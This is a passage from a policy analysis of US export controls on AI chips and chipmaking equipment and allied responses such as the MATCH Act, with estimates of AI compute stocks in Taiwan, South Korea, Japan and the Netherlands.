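Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these earlier arrangements. The objection has some force. An operator that signed a Chinese customer in 2024 could point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, under which the service was outside the EAR. If it provided the same service to the same customer on the same chips before and after November 19, it is hard to identify anything it exported, reexported or transferred in-country that day.

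BIS can answer that the chips have always been subject to the EAR, and that the opinions concerned the service rather than the hardware. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because suppliers already needed a license to sell advanced chips to the same Chinese companies. On this view, a Chinese company that uses thousands of chips every day has become their end user, whoever owns them. But that argument seems to apply equally to a customer using 100 chips, or to a recommender system, and BIS has restricted neither. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

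BIS words the sanction as a warning about future exports, so the threat works even if a court would reject the claim that these operators are already breaking the law. A data center that expects to replace its chips every few years can't easily ignore the threat, but one that plans to close or switch to Chinese chips has less to lose.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department says that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider a range of consequences:

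- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips going there
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and individuals involved

These rules give a host government a reason to police its own data centers, although they give US officials no authority over that government. If Japan ignored a large unlicensed rental business, for example, Washington could require a license for chips going to any buyer in Japan, including companies with no Chinese customers. This would also hurt Nvidia and the other American companies that sell there, so the threat is more credible against a small market than a large one.

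### Chips that foundries make for other companies

BIS uses a different method for foundries, which often cannot tell how a customer will use a finished chip. A designer might describe an AI processor as a chip for cars or phones, or have a foundry make small pieces that someone else later combines into a larger processor. In 2024 investigators found that some Huawei AI processors contained silicon another Chinese company had ordered from TSMC.

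The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and chip-packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip for data centers. Packaging means putting the bare silicon into a protective case with electrical connections. Most modern phone processors are also made with these processes, so the presumption initially covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI training.

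The rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption. In South Korea's *Electronic Times*, 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, sets them out:

1. The chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status under the US rules.
2. The foundry itself verifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.
3. A packaging company on a US-approved list does the packaging and verifies the transistor count.

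An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the transistor limit separates large AI processors from most phone chips, and no one has to predict how a buyer will use a chip. Small designers without approved status relied mainly on the second and third routes.

The November 2026 rule closes those two routes to any designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country to which AI chips now need a US license, such as China or Singapore. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies in Southeast Asia to order chips just under the transistor limit. A Singaporean designer with no connection to China also loses these routes and must now seek approved or authorized status.

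Samsung is affected as both a foundry and a packager. The approved packaging list has 24 companies, six of them Korean: Samsung Electronics, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. All six can still verify chips for designers in Korea, Japan or Europe. Their verification no longer overcomes the presumption for designers in China or Singapore, so being on the list is worth less to these companies.

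The new rule affected shipments almost immediately. Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers that they would suspend deliveries of some chips until they had US licenses, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), which relays reporting by the *Financial Times* and Reuters. The *Financial Times* named Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as Samsung's Chinese customers. The suspension covered only part of what these companies buy, and its size is unknown. TSMC paused orders for chips at 16 nanometers and below that the rule covers.

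This also affects phone chips, whose makers could previously avoid the license requirement by showing that a chip was not for AI. An industry source expected the United States to license chips for consumer phones but warned that the delay could seriously disrupt production. In Taiwan, analysts cited by SETN's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看* expected customer checks to add uncertainty in the short term but expected little real damage to Taiwan's chip industry.

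#### Designers in allied countries

The rule may also affect foundry orders that involve no Chinese company. *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* (이, 2026), in another Korean newspaper, *Segye Ilbo*, reports that foundries and packagers now need a license to export certain advanced chips to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. If so, the designer's status can create a license requirement even when the destination does not. This would be an exception to the general rule that ordinary sales to the host states need no license. Morrison Foerster describes the change more narrowly, as fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

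Designers in the host states face less risk from either version for now, because the 2025 rule treated designers from Taiwan and other trusted countries as authorized for an initial period that is now ending. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for seeking approved status from April to December 31, 2026, after which applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. BIS expected 20 more designers to gain approval because of the extra time.

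A Korean start-up that designs AI chips and has Samsung make them therefore has a reason to apply to BIS, even though neither company is American and the chips may never leave Korea. If BIS refused, the start-up might still use the second or third route for a small chip. A large AI processor would exceed the transistor limit, so the presumption would still apply to it.

Even here, BIS controls deliveries for particular designers rather than the factory's total output, which the rule neither limits nor makes the foundry report.

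### What an allied company trains for itself

Current US rules restrict which customers an allied data center or foundry may serve, but none of them limits the AI models an allied company trains for its own use.

Suppose a Korean company with no Chinese parent owns 100,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 1.6 billion, and uses them only for its own models. That total is more than 130 times the threshold in § 744.24, but none of it counts toward the threshold. At half their top speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. That run would be a hundred times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, and the company would not have to tell BIS about it before or after.

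The Korean company could need a license if it trained the model for a Chinese client, even if the client never logged in to the data center, because Section 744.24 covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. It would not need a license to train an identical model for a Japanese client, using the same number of FLOP on the same chips.

BIS might be able to write an end-use control based on the size of a training run instead of the customer's nationality, but has not done so. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have filled the gap either, because it would have let a Korean company do a training run of any size on its own chips in Korea.

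## What happens when an allied government objects

BIS has no police power in the host states, so its officers cannot seize a machine in Japan or arrest a manager in Seoul. When BIS forbids a foreign company to serve a customer, the ban works only if the company obeys. BIS can penalize a company that disobeys, but the company's own government may want the sale to go ahead and may have the legal power to require it.

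### How US penalties work on foreign firms

Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can fine a company up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a foreign toolmaker sold a $100 million machine without a license that US law required, the fine could reach $200 million. Willful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

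A Dutch or Korean court would not normally collect such a fine for the US government, so BIS depends on assets and business that US courts can reach. Large chip companies have plenty of both. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, TSMC has fabs in Arizona, and Samsung has fabs in Texas.

BIS can also cut a company off from American goods and technology. A denial order forbids anyone to supply the company with items subject to the EAR, while the Entity List requires suppliers to get a license first. In April 2018 BIS issued a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that used American chips. Within weeks ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

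A denial order against ASML would stop its own San Diego factory from sending it light sources. It would also hurt Intel and every other American chipmaker that buys ASML's machines, so the threat of a full denial order is hard to believe. Fines and narrower restrictions are more credible. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the silicon that ended up in Huawei's AI processors.

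### The Soviet pipeline dispute

Western European governments openly resisted US export controls in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors, many of which used American parts or designs. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan banned American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies that made such equipment using licensed American technology.

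The European governments wanted the gas and the contracts. Britain used a 1980 law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, to forbid several companies from complying with the ban. France ordered Dresser-France, a Texas company's subsidiary, to deliver its compressors. Dresser-France shipped them in August, and the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. A federal court in Washington refused the parent company's request to suspend the cutoff. The Commerce Department then penalized other European companies that had shipped equipment.

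Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them. The companies had suffered losses, but the European governments had kept the contracts in force.

### The Sensor judgment

A Dutch court ruled on the same US regulations in September 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland*. Sensor was a Dutch company owned, through another Dutch company, by Geosource of Houston. It had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, ground-vibration sensors used to find oil and gas, to a French company that intended them for the Soviet Union. In July Sensor told the buyer it could not deliver because, as an American company's subsidiary, it had to respect the US embargo. The buyer asked the District Court in The Hague for an urgent order.

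Dutch law governed the contract, since the seller was Dutch. The court accepted that a foreign country's export rules might still matter if the contract had a close enough connection with that country. But it would not give effect to rules that claimed more authority than international law allows. The starting point was that a state may not regulate conduct outside its territory, so the court examined the recognized exceptions:

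- Nationality. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad. Sensor was incorporated and managed in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries treats a company as belonging to the country under whose laws it was formed. Having an American owner did not make Sensor American.
- Protection. A state may act against conduct abroad that threatens its security, its creditworthiness or similar interests. The court held that the foreign policy aims of the embargo did not qualify.
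- Effects. A state may act against conduct abroad that has direct and unlawful effects on its territory. The court could not see how a non-American company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have such effects in the United States.

The court ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones by October 18, 1982, or pay a penalty for each day of delay. It did not accept the US embargo as a defense, even though obeying the court exposed Sensor to punishment in the United States.

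The judgment would be of limited help to an ASML customer, because it was an interim decision by a lower court and the US claim it rejected rested on who owned the seller. Today's foreign direct product rules base US jurisdiction on the American technology or equipment used to make an item, which the court did not have to consider. The European Communities objected to that basis in 1982, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality, but the United States has relied on it far more since.

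A case like Sensor also requires a buyer willing to sue. A toolmaker can avoid such a suit by stating in its contracts that it need not deliver if US export rules forbid it.

### The EU blocking statute

The European Union adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 after the United States threatened to punish foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the US laws listed in its annex and bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. Companies that suffer losses because of those laws can sue for damages. A company that would be seriously harmed by disobeying a listed law can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

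The annex to the EU blocking statute, as the Commission revised it in 2018, lists US laws on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Control Reform Act or the Export Administration Regulations. ASML can therefore follow a BIS rule on sales to China without violating the statute. The Commission could add a law to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. That would help governments that oppose the US rules, but ASML would then risk penalties in Europe for obeying them and in the United States for ignoring them.

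The statute applies only in the EU, so of the four host states it covers only the Netherlands. It has also been weak in practice. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project, even though the statute forbade it to comply with the sanctions. Total had said that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing.

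Proving that a company left because of US sanctions is difficult, since it can cite commercial reasons. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. If the evidence suggests that the company was complying with a US law listed in the EU's blocking statute, the company must prove otherwise. Courts must also weigh the losses it would suffer by disobeying US law.

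### Why firms usually obey

Foreign companies can comply quickly, as TSMC did in 2020. On May 15, BIS extended US jurisdiction to chips that foreign fabs made from Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that date and stopped shipments in mid-September, when a grace period ended. Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, providing about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019.

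TSMC could not have run its fabs for long without American machines, spare parts and software, and its largest customers were American. Obeying the US controls also cost it little, because other customers wanted the capacity, and its revenue rose by about a quarter in 2020.

ASML reacted even faster in October 2022. Days after BIS restricted the help Americans could give advanced Chinese fabs, ASML told its US employees to stop serving customers in China, although the Netherlands had not yet adopted matching rules. Samsung and TSMC's decision to suspend some Chinese deliveries in November 2026 fits the same pattern.

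However, the host government did not order the company to keep selling in any of these cases. France gave Dresser-France such an order in 1982, and the company shipped the goods. The evidence that firms obey Washington therefore comes mostly from disputes in which their own governments did not try to stop them. Total is a partial exception, because EU law prohibited compliance, but no government ordered it to stay in Iran. A government's complaint is unlikely to change a company's decision, but a direct order might.

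### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress could force a similar choice on ASML and Tokyo Electron. Republicans and Democrats introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the House on April 2, 2026, with a companion bill in the Senate. It would require US officials to ask allied governments to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China. If those governments did not act in time, US officials would have to impose US controls on the allies' machines.

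#### The deadline and the fallback

As introduced, the bill gives US agencies 60 days to list the machines and factories it covers. The machines include all deep ultraviolet immersion lithography systems, which are older than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines but can still print advanced chips. They also include other equipment that China does not make in large numbers and of comparable quality. US officials must begin talks with the allies immediately and brief Congress within 90 days.

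After 150 days, US officials must either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted the controls or name the countries that have not. They must extend US jurisdiction to the covered machines exported by any country they name. They could lift these controls once the country adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that it had weakened its rules.

The legal basis for the fallback is very broad. The bill counts a foreign machine as one that the United States can control if any of these conditions is met:

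- The machine, or the plant or major equipment that made it, is the direct product of US technology or software.
- The machine contains any controlled American content, however little.
- It contains a chip that someone presumably designed or made with technology, software or equipment subject to the EAR.

The last condition alone could cover nearly every modern chipmaking machine, because all of them contain chips and most chip factories use American equipment. ASML could replace every American part in a lithography system and still need control chips from a factory that uses an American etching machine.

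The House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, later offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gave the allies more time and softened some of the restrictions:

| Provision | Bill of April 2 | Substitute of April 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to sell covered machines | Denied | Presumed denied, with room for exceptions |
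| Servicing at restricted factories | License required, and applications denied | License required |

Both versions would expire after five years. Both exempt sales to existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as the memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, as long as their current owners keep them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment also removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut very fine structures into wafers at low temperatures.

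If BIS imposed the fallback, the substitute would require it to write directly to the chief executives of the allied toolmakers, explaining their new obligations and the US penalties for violating them. BIS would not need the Dutch or Japanese government to pass on the order.

The substitute also suggests that BIS could act indirectly, by restricting the use of essential American components in allied machines or by applying the existing ban on dealing with illegally supplied items. A Dutch engineer who repaired a Dutch machine in Shanghai could then violate US law if the machine had arrived there without the required US license.

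#### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters argue that current rules let China buy from one ally what another refuses to sell. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, calls this the "allied gap". If Applied Materials cannot sell a machine to a Chinese fab but a Japanese competitor can sell a similar one, the American company loses revenue and the fab still gets the equipment. The sponsors therefore present the bill as a way to protect American companies as well as national security.

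They also think the leverage from these machines will not last. According to the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), China is subsidizing its chip industry in the way that helped it dominate solar panels. The Senate sponsors want to stop China from buying "chokepoint" equipment that it cannot build itself, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). If Chinese toolmakers can buy foreign machines and components, they can study and use them while developing replacements.

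The military argument is in the original bill's findings, which state that AI is changing the balance of power. They also state that Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, are trying to make advanced chips and are important to China's efforts to combine civilian and military technology.

China already has many lithography machines, which need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates. A ban on new sales alone would let Chinese fabs keep running these machines for years. Restricting servicing could reduce the fabs' output much sooner.

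The deadline is also a response to frustration with repeated negotiations. Successive US administrations have spent years negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and each new American rule starts the process again. If the law imposed US controls once the deadline passed, an ally could no longer gain sales for its companies by delaying. The sponsors can also point out that the bill requires diplomacy first and lets allies replace the US controls with their own.

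#### The Dutch case

The Dutch government objected early to the MATCH Act. By late June, cabinet members had visited Washington twice within a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The government formally rejected it in November, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's China sales was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

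The Dutch parliament, a broad majority of which had called on Congress not to pass the bill in its present form, then took the unusual step of writing to Congress directly. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that the two countries' dependence on each other is most obvious in semiconductors, and that the legislation replaces partnership with coercion. The members also argued that Washington could damage the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

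That warning has a plausible economic basis. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and it pays for developing new machines partly out of current sales. American toolmakers would also lose revenue. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together had about $19 billion of Chinese revenue at risk in 2025.

On December 4, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would send its own letter. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). He said several European countries were willing to act together and that Europe should be able to decide its own economic future.

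The Dutch objection relies heavily on existing rules. The Netherlands already requires licenses for ASML's immersion lithography machines, so it can block sales it considers dangerous. But it can also approve a sale that Washington would refuse. Sponsors of tighter US controls see this as a gap, while the Dutch government considers the decision its right. Both sides accept that some sales to China should be stopped, but they disagree about how many and who should decide.

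The Dutch government could do more than write letters. It could ask the Commission to add the MATCH Act to the blocking statute's annex, or ask the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows trade measures against a country that uses economic pressure to force a policy change. It could also try to order ASML to honor a contract, as France did with Dresser-France, if Dutch law gave it the power. Each step would leave ASML caught in a dispute between two governments, and ASML needs its American suppliers and customers. Dutch ministers therefore have good reason to focus on keeping the bill from passing.

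#### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act 36 to 8. In July its supporters tried to attach it to the Senate version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of amendments would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching the MATCH Act would improve its chances considerably. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

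On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the three bills in the package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that his was the last approval needed from the lawmakers negotiating it. The negotiated version gives allies 150 days, as the original bill did, but would let ASML and other toolmakers service restricted machines in China with US permission. The original would have refused all such requests.

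The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned an urgent trip to Washington the following week. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the legislation might be delayed until the next year. The MATCH Act was still a bill at that point, so neither the 150-day clock nor the fallback had legal force. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

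### What the bill would leave alone

The bill, like the argument between Washington and The Hague, is about China. It restricts sales to a short list of "countries of concern", mainly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the servicing of machines there. It also covers factories belonging to certain Chinese companies, whether or not they are in China. If SMIC opened a fab in Japan, a Japanese engineer might need a license to service its machines.

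Apart from such Chinese-linked sites, the bill would not regulate what the allies make and use at home. ASML could build any number of lithography machines and install them in the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron could equip a new Japanese fab, and TSMC could double its production of AI chips in Taiwan. The bill would not make them count the chips, report them to an international body or admit inspectors. It also would not limit the models a Dutch or Korean company trains. Neither the sponsors nor the Dutch government has emphasized this, since neither is trying to regulate AI inside the allied countries.

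If Congress passed a law asking allies to limit model training, it could copy the MATCH Act's 150-day deadline, but it would need a different fallback for when allies missed it. Under the MATCH Act, BIS could respond to a missed deadline by blocking ASML's next sale to China. That wouldn't work if a Dutch company trained a model on chips it already owned, because there would be no sale to block.

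## Fabs, chips and computing power inside the four countries

Companies and public institutes in the four host states own a small share of the world's AI chips. They already have enough to train models above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and their share is growing quickly, especially in South Korea.

It helps to sort the chips into three stocks:

- US-designed chips that local buyers have imported, or bought from a fab in their own country
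- locally designed chips that a fab made with American machines or software
- anything made without controlled US technology

US export law covers the chips in the first two stocks if they are powerful enough to be on the control list, though most sales need no license. It does not cover the third stock.

### Estimates for whole countries

None of the four governments publishes a register of the AI chips on its territory, so the nearest substitute is estimates from customs records. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of such estimates by the research group Epoch AI, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The four host states together hold less than the remaining 18 percent or so, because that share also includes India, the Gulf states, the rest of Europe and all other countries.

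Customs records for these four countries are unusually hard to interpret. Taiwan imports processors, builds them into servers and exports the servers. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* reports that South Korea imported $25.6 billion of chips and servers in 2023 and Taiwan $12.2 billion. It attributes East Asia's large chip imports mainly to manufacturing and assembly. Dutch server imports rose 137 percent between 2020 and 2023, but those figures include ordinary servers, and many goods that land in Rotterdam continue to other countries.

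Ownership records don't fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of it is in the host states. The database behind that figure, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), tracks large US cloud companies, the developer xAI and Chinese customers, but does not list Korean or Dutch owners separately. A chip in Osaka may also belong to an American company and be used by a customer in Paris. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

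The most concrete figures therefore come from announcements of specific clusters and purchases. They are useful as minimums, but adding them up would not give a national total.

### Taiwan

TSMC earned a record 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes chips for phones, cars and other products. For the most advanced logic chips, the type used as the main processor in an AI chip, TSMC's share is about 90 percent, according to the notes to a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It.

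AI processors mostly use TSMC's older 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer process families, which it runs largely in Tainan. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese report, found that orders for AI servers kept both families at full capacity in the second quarter. Probably only two or three plants can run the 5-nanometer process, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. TSMC began volume production of its newest process, 2-nanometer, in late 2025 at fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, according to *Geopolitics* (2026), an online guide to the chip industry, and Apple has been an important early customer. Inspectors who watched only the 2-nanometer fabs would miss most of the AI chips made today.

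TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Some production is moving abroad. TSMC's Arizona fab already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and should reach 2-nanometer production by 2028.

Almost all the AI chips that TSMC makes are American designs, and most leave Taiwan. The stock that stays is much smaller:

- In 2025 Nvidia and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced a Taiwanese data center with 10,000 Blackwell chips. Foxconn planned to open a first section, in Kaohsiung, in the first half of 2026.
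- Nano 4, a supercomputer at the national computing center, has 1,760 H200s. An H200 is an H100 with more memory and the same top speed.
- Nvidia has its own system in Kaohsiung, Taipei-1, with 512 H100s.

How many chips American cloud companies keep in Taiwan is not public.

Taiwanese companies have plenty of design skill but sell few data center AI chips under their own brands. MediaTek, best known for phone processors, has worked with Google on its AI chips, and the design-services company Alchip has done similar work for Amazon. These chips belong to American customers, so they fit best in the first stock, though some of their designers work in Taiwan.

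### South Korea

South Korea matters most for memory. SK Hynix and Samsung supplied about 88 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in early 2026, according to Closelook's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). That market analysis is anonymous, and its figure is best treated as approximate. The two companies design this memory themselves and make it with many American machines, so it belongs to the second stock. Most of it leaves Korea to be packaged with processors made elsewhere. SK Hynix in turn depends on TSMC to make the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks.

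Samsung is far weaker as a foundry, with 5.9 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, slightly ahead of China's SMIC at 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Part of Samsung's growth that quarter came from making the bottom layers of memory stacks, 蘇 reported, so its logic and memory businesses are becoming harder to separate.

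#### The 260,000 Nvidia chips

In October 2025, Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 AI chips. Nam (2026), in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, gives the allocation:

| Buyer | Chips |
|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 60,000 |
| Samsung Electronics | 50,000 |
| SK Group | 50,000 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 |
| Korean government | 50,000 |

The planned chips are Blackwells, and the B200 is a common version. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, about 2.3 times that of an H100. If all 260,000 were B200s, they would equal about 590,000 H100s.

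Far fewer chips have arrived. On November 9, 2026, a vice minister said that 10,000 chips bought with a 2025 supplementary budget were in the country and in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Days later the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government had "secured" computing power equal to about 21,000 B200s, or 48,000 H100s, which could include chips on order as well as those already running. Bae expected the rest of the government's 50,000 chips by early 2027, but gave no delivery figures for the companies, which are due to receive 210,000 of the total.

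Nvidia reconfirmed the plan on November 13, the day after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Some uncertainty remains because Huang often relied on verbal agreements. An industry official told Nam that these might need a review to make sure they led to deliveries.

Developers have also announced Korean data center sites of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. One gigawatt could run roughly 400,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, so the larger site alone could hold more chips than the 2025 plan. But many announced sites never reach their full size.

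#### Korean AI processors

Two Korean start-ups sell AI processors for data centers. One of them, Rebellions, has Samsung make its Rebel-Quad chip on a 4-nanometer process. The chip performs about 2,050 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,400, slightly more than an H100's.

TSMC makes FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, which uses memory from SK Hynix. The RNGD's TPP is about 4,100, below the 4,800 threshold, but a separate test of speed per square millimeter of silicon can still put a chip like this in the strictest US category. FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced cards in January 2026. Together, the cards have about as much processing power as 1,000 H100s, or about 2 percent of what the Korean government says it has secured from Nvidia.

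Both chips were designed for inference rather than training, so Korea's stock of local designs matters even less for a training limit than the totals suggest. These designs may also become more dependent on American technology, because the government and Nvidia plan to connect Korean AI chips to NVLink, Nvidia's system for linking processors.

### Japan

Japan's strengths are equipment and materials. Besides Tokyo Electron's coating machines, Japanese companies make cleaning machines (Screen), testers for finished chips (Advantest), saws and grinders for wafers (Disco) and inspection tools for the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography (Lasertec). An agreement that counted chipmaking machines would need Japanese records as well as Dutch ones.

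Japan does not yet make leading-edge processors. To change that, the government has given about $15 billion in support to Rapidus, a company that Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and others founded in 2022. Rapidus has one fab, in Chitose on the northern island of Hokkaido. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the fab had a working extreme ultraviolet machine and a 2-nanometer prototype, but no customer had committed to large orders. That month Rapidus was also adding packaging and chip analysis nearby, according to *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (Wang, 2026).

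Rapidus has since delayed the chips that matter most here. On December 3, 2026, it said that some advanced chips would not enter mass production until the year ending March 2029 or later, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Rapidus still expects to start making others in the year ending March 2028. 凤凰网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), which draws on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that the earlier chips are general-purpose ones for uses such as cars and robots, while the delayed ones are for AI data centers.

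Rapidus blames rising customer requirements, but it may also have a manufacturing problem. It has made working transistors but reportedly struggles to combine them into working memory cells, according to *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026). Every modern processor needs millions of these cells to hold data close to its calculating circuits. Japan therefore looks unlikely to produce AI processors on a large scale before 2029, unless a foreign company makes them there. TSMC already makes older types of chips in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and said in February 2026 that it planned to make 3-nanometer chips there.

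Japan's AI computing power consists mostly of Nvidia chips. SoftBank said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000, including over 4,000 Blackwells. A public research system near Tokyo, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 H200s. These clusters are larger than those of most companies or universities, but small compared with American sites that have hundreds of thousands of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* says Japan, once a leader in traditional supercomputing, plays a marginal role in AI. Europe 2031 notes plans for Japanese sites of several hundred megawatts, which would be much larger than the current clusters if developers completed them.

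Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also trains models, is Japan's main designer of AI processors. It uses its MN-Core chips in its own computers and in 2024 chose Samsung to make a 2-nanometer successor. The successor would be designed in Japan, made in Korea and sent back to Japan, so the two host states would have to agree on which of them should count it. Preferred Networks has not said how many MN-Core chips it has made.

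### The Netherlands

The Netherlands makes the most important machines in the supply chain but has few fabs of its own. ASML sold 48 extreme ultraviolet machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. Nearly all go to chipmakers abroad. The country's own plants, such as NXP's in Nijmegen, make older kinds of chips for cars and other equipment, and none makes processors comparable to an H100.

Two lesser-known Dutch companies also make important chipmaking tools. ASM International builds machines that deposit films one atomic layer at a time, and Besi makes equipment for bonding chips together.

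The largest well-documented group of AI chips in the Netherlands is in Snellius, the national research supercomputer in Amsterdam, which has 352 H100s and some older Nvidia chips. That is 22 times the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities, so the agreement they propose would require monitoring even for a computer used by universities. A planned AI supercomputer in Groningen, with about €200 million in European, national and regional funding, would add to the public total. Microsoft and Google run large commercial data centers in the country, but there is no public count of the AI chips in them.

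The computing power that Dutch companies own is also a poor measure of how much is in the Netherlands. Nebius, a cloud company headquartered in Amsterdam, has much of its computing power in Finland and the United States. A limit on Dutch companies would cover those machines, which a limit on chips in the Netherlands would miss.

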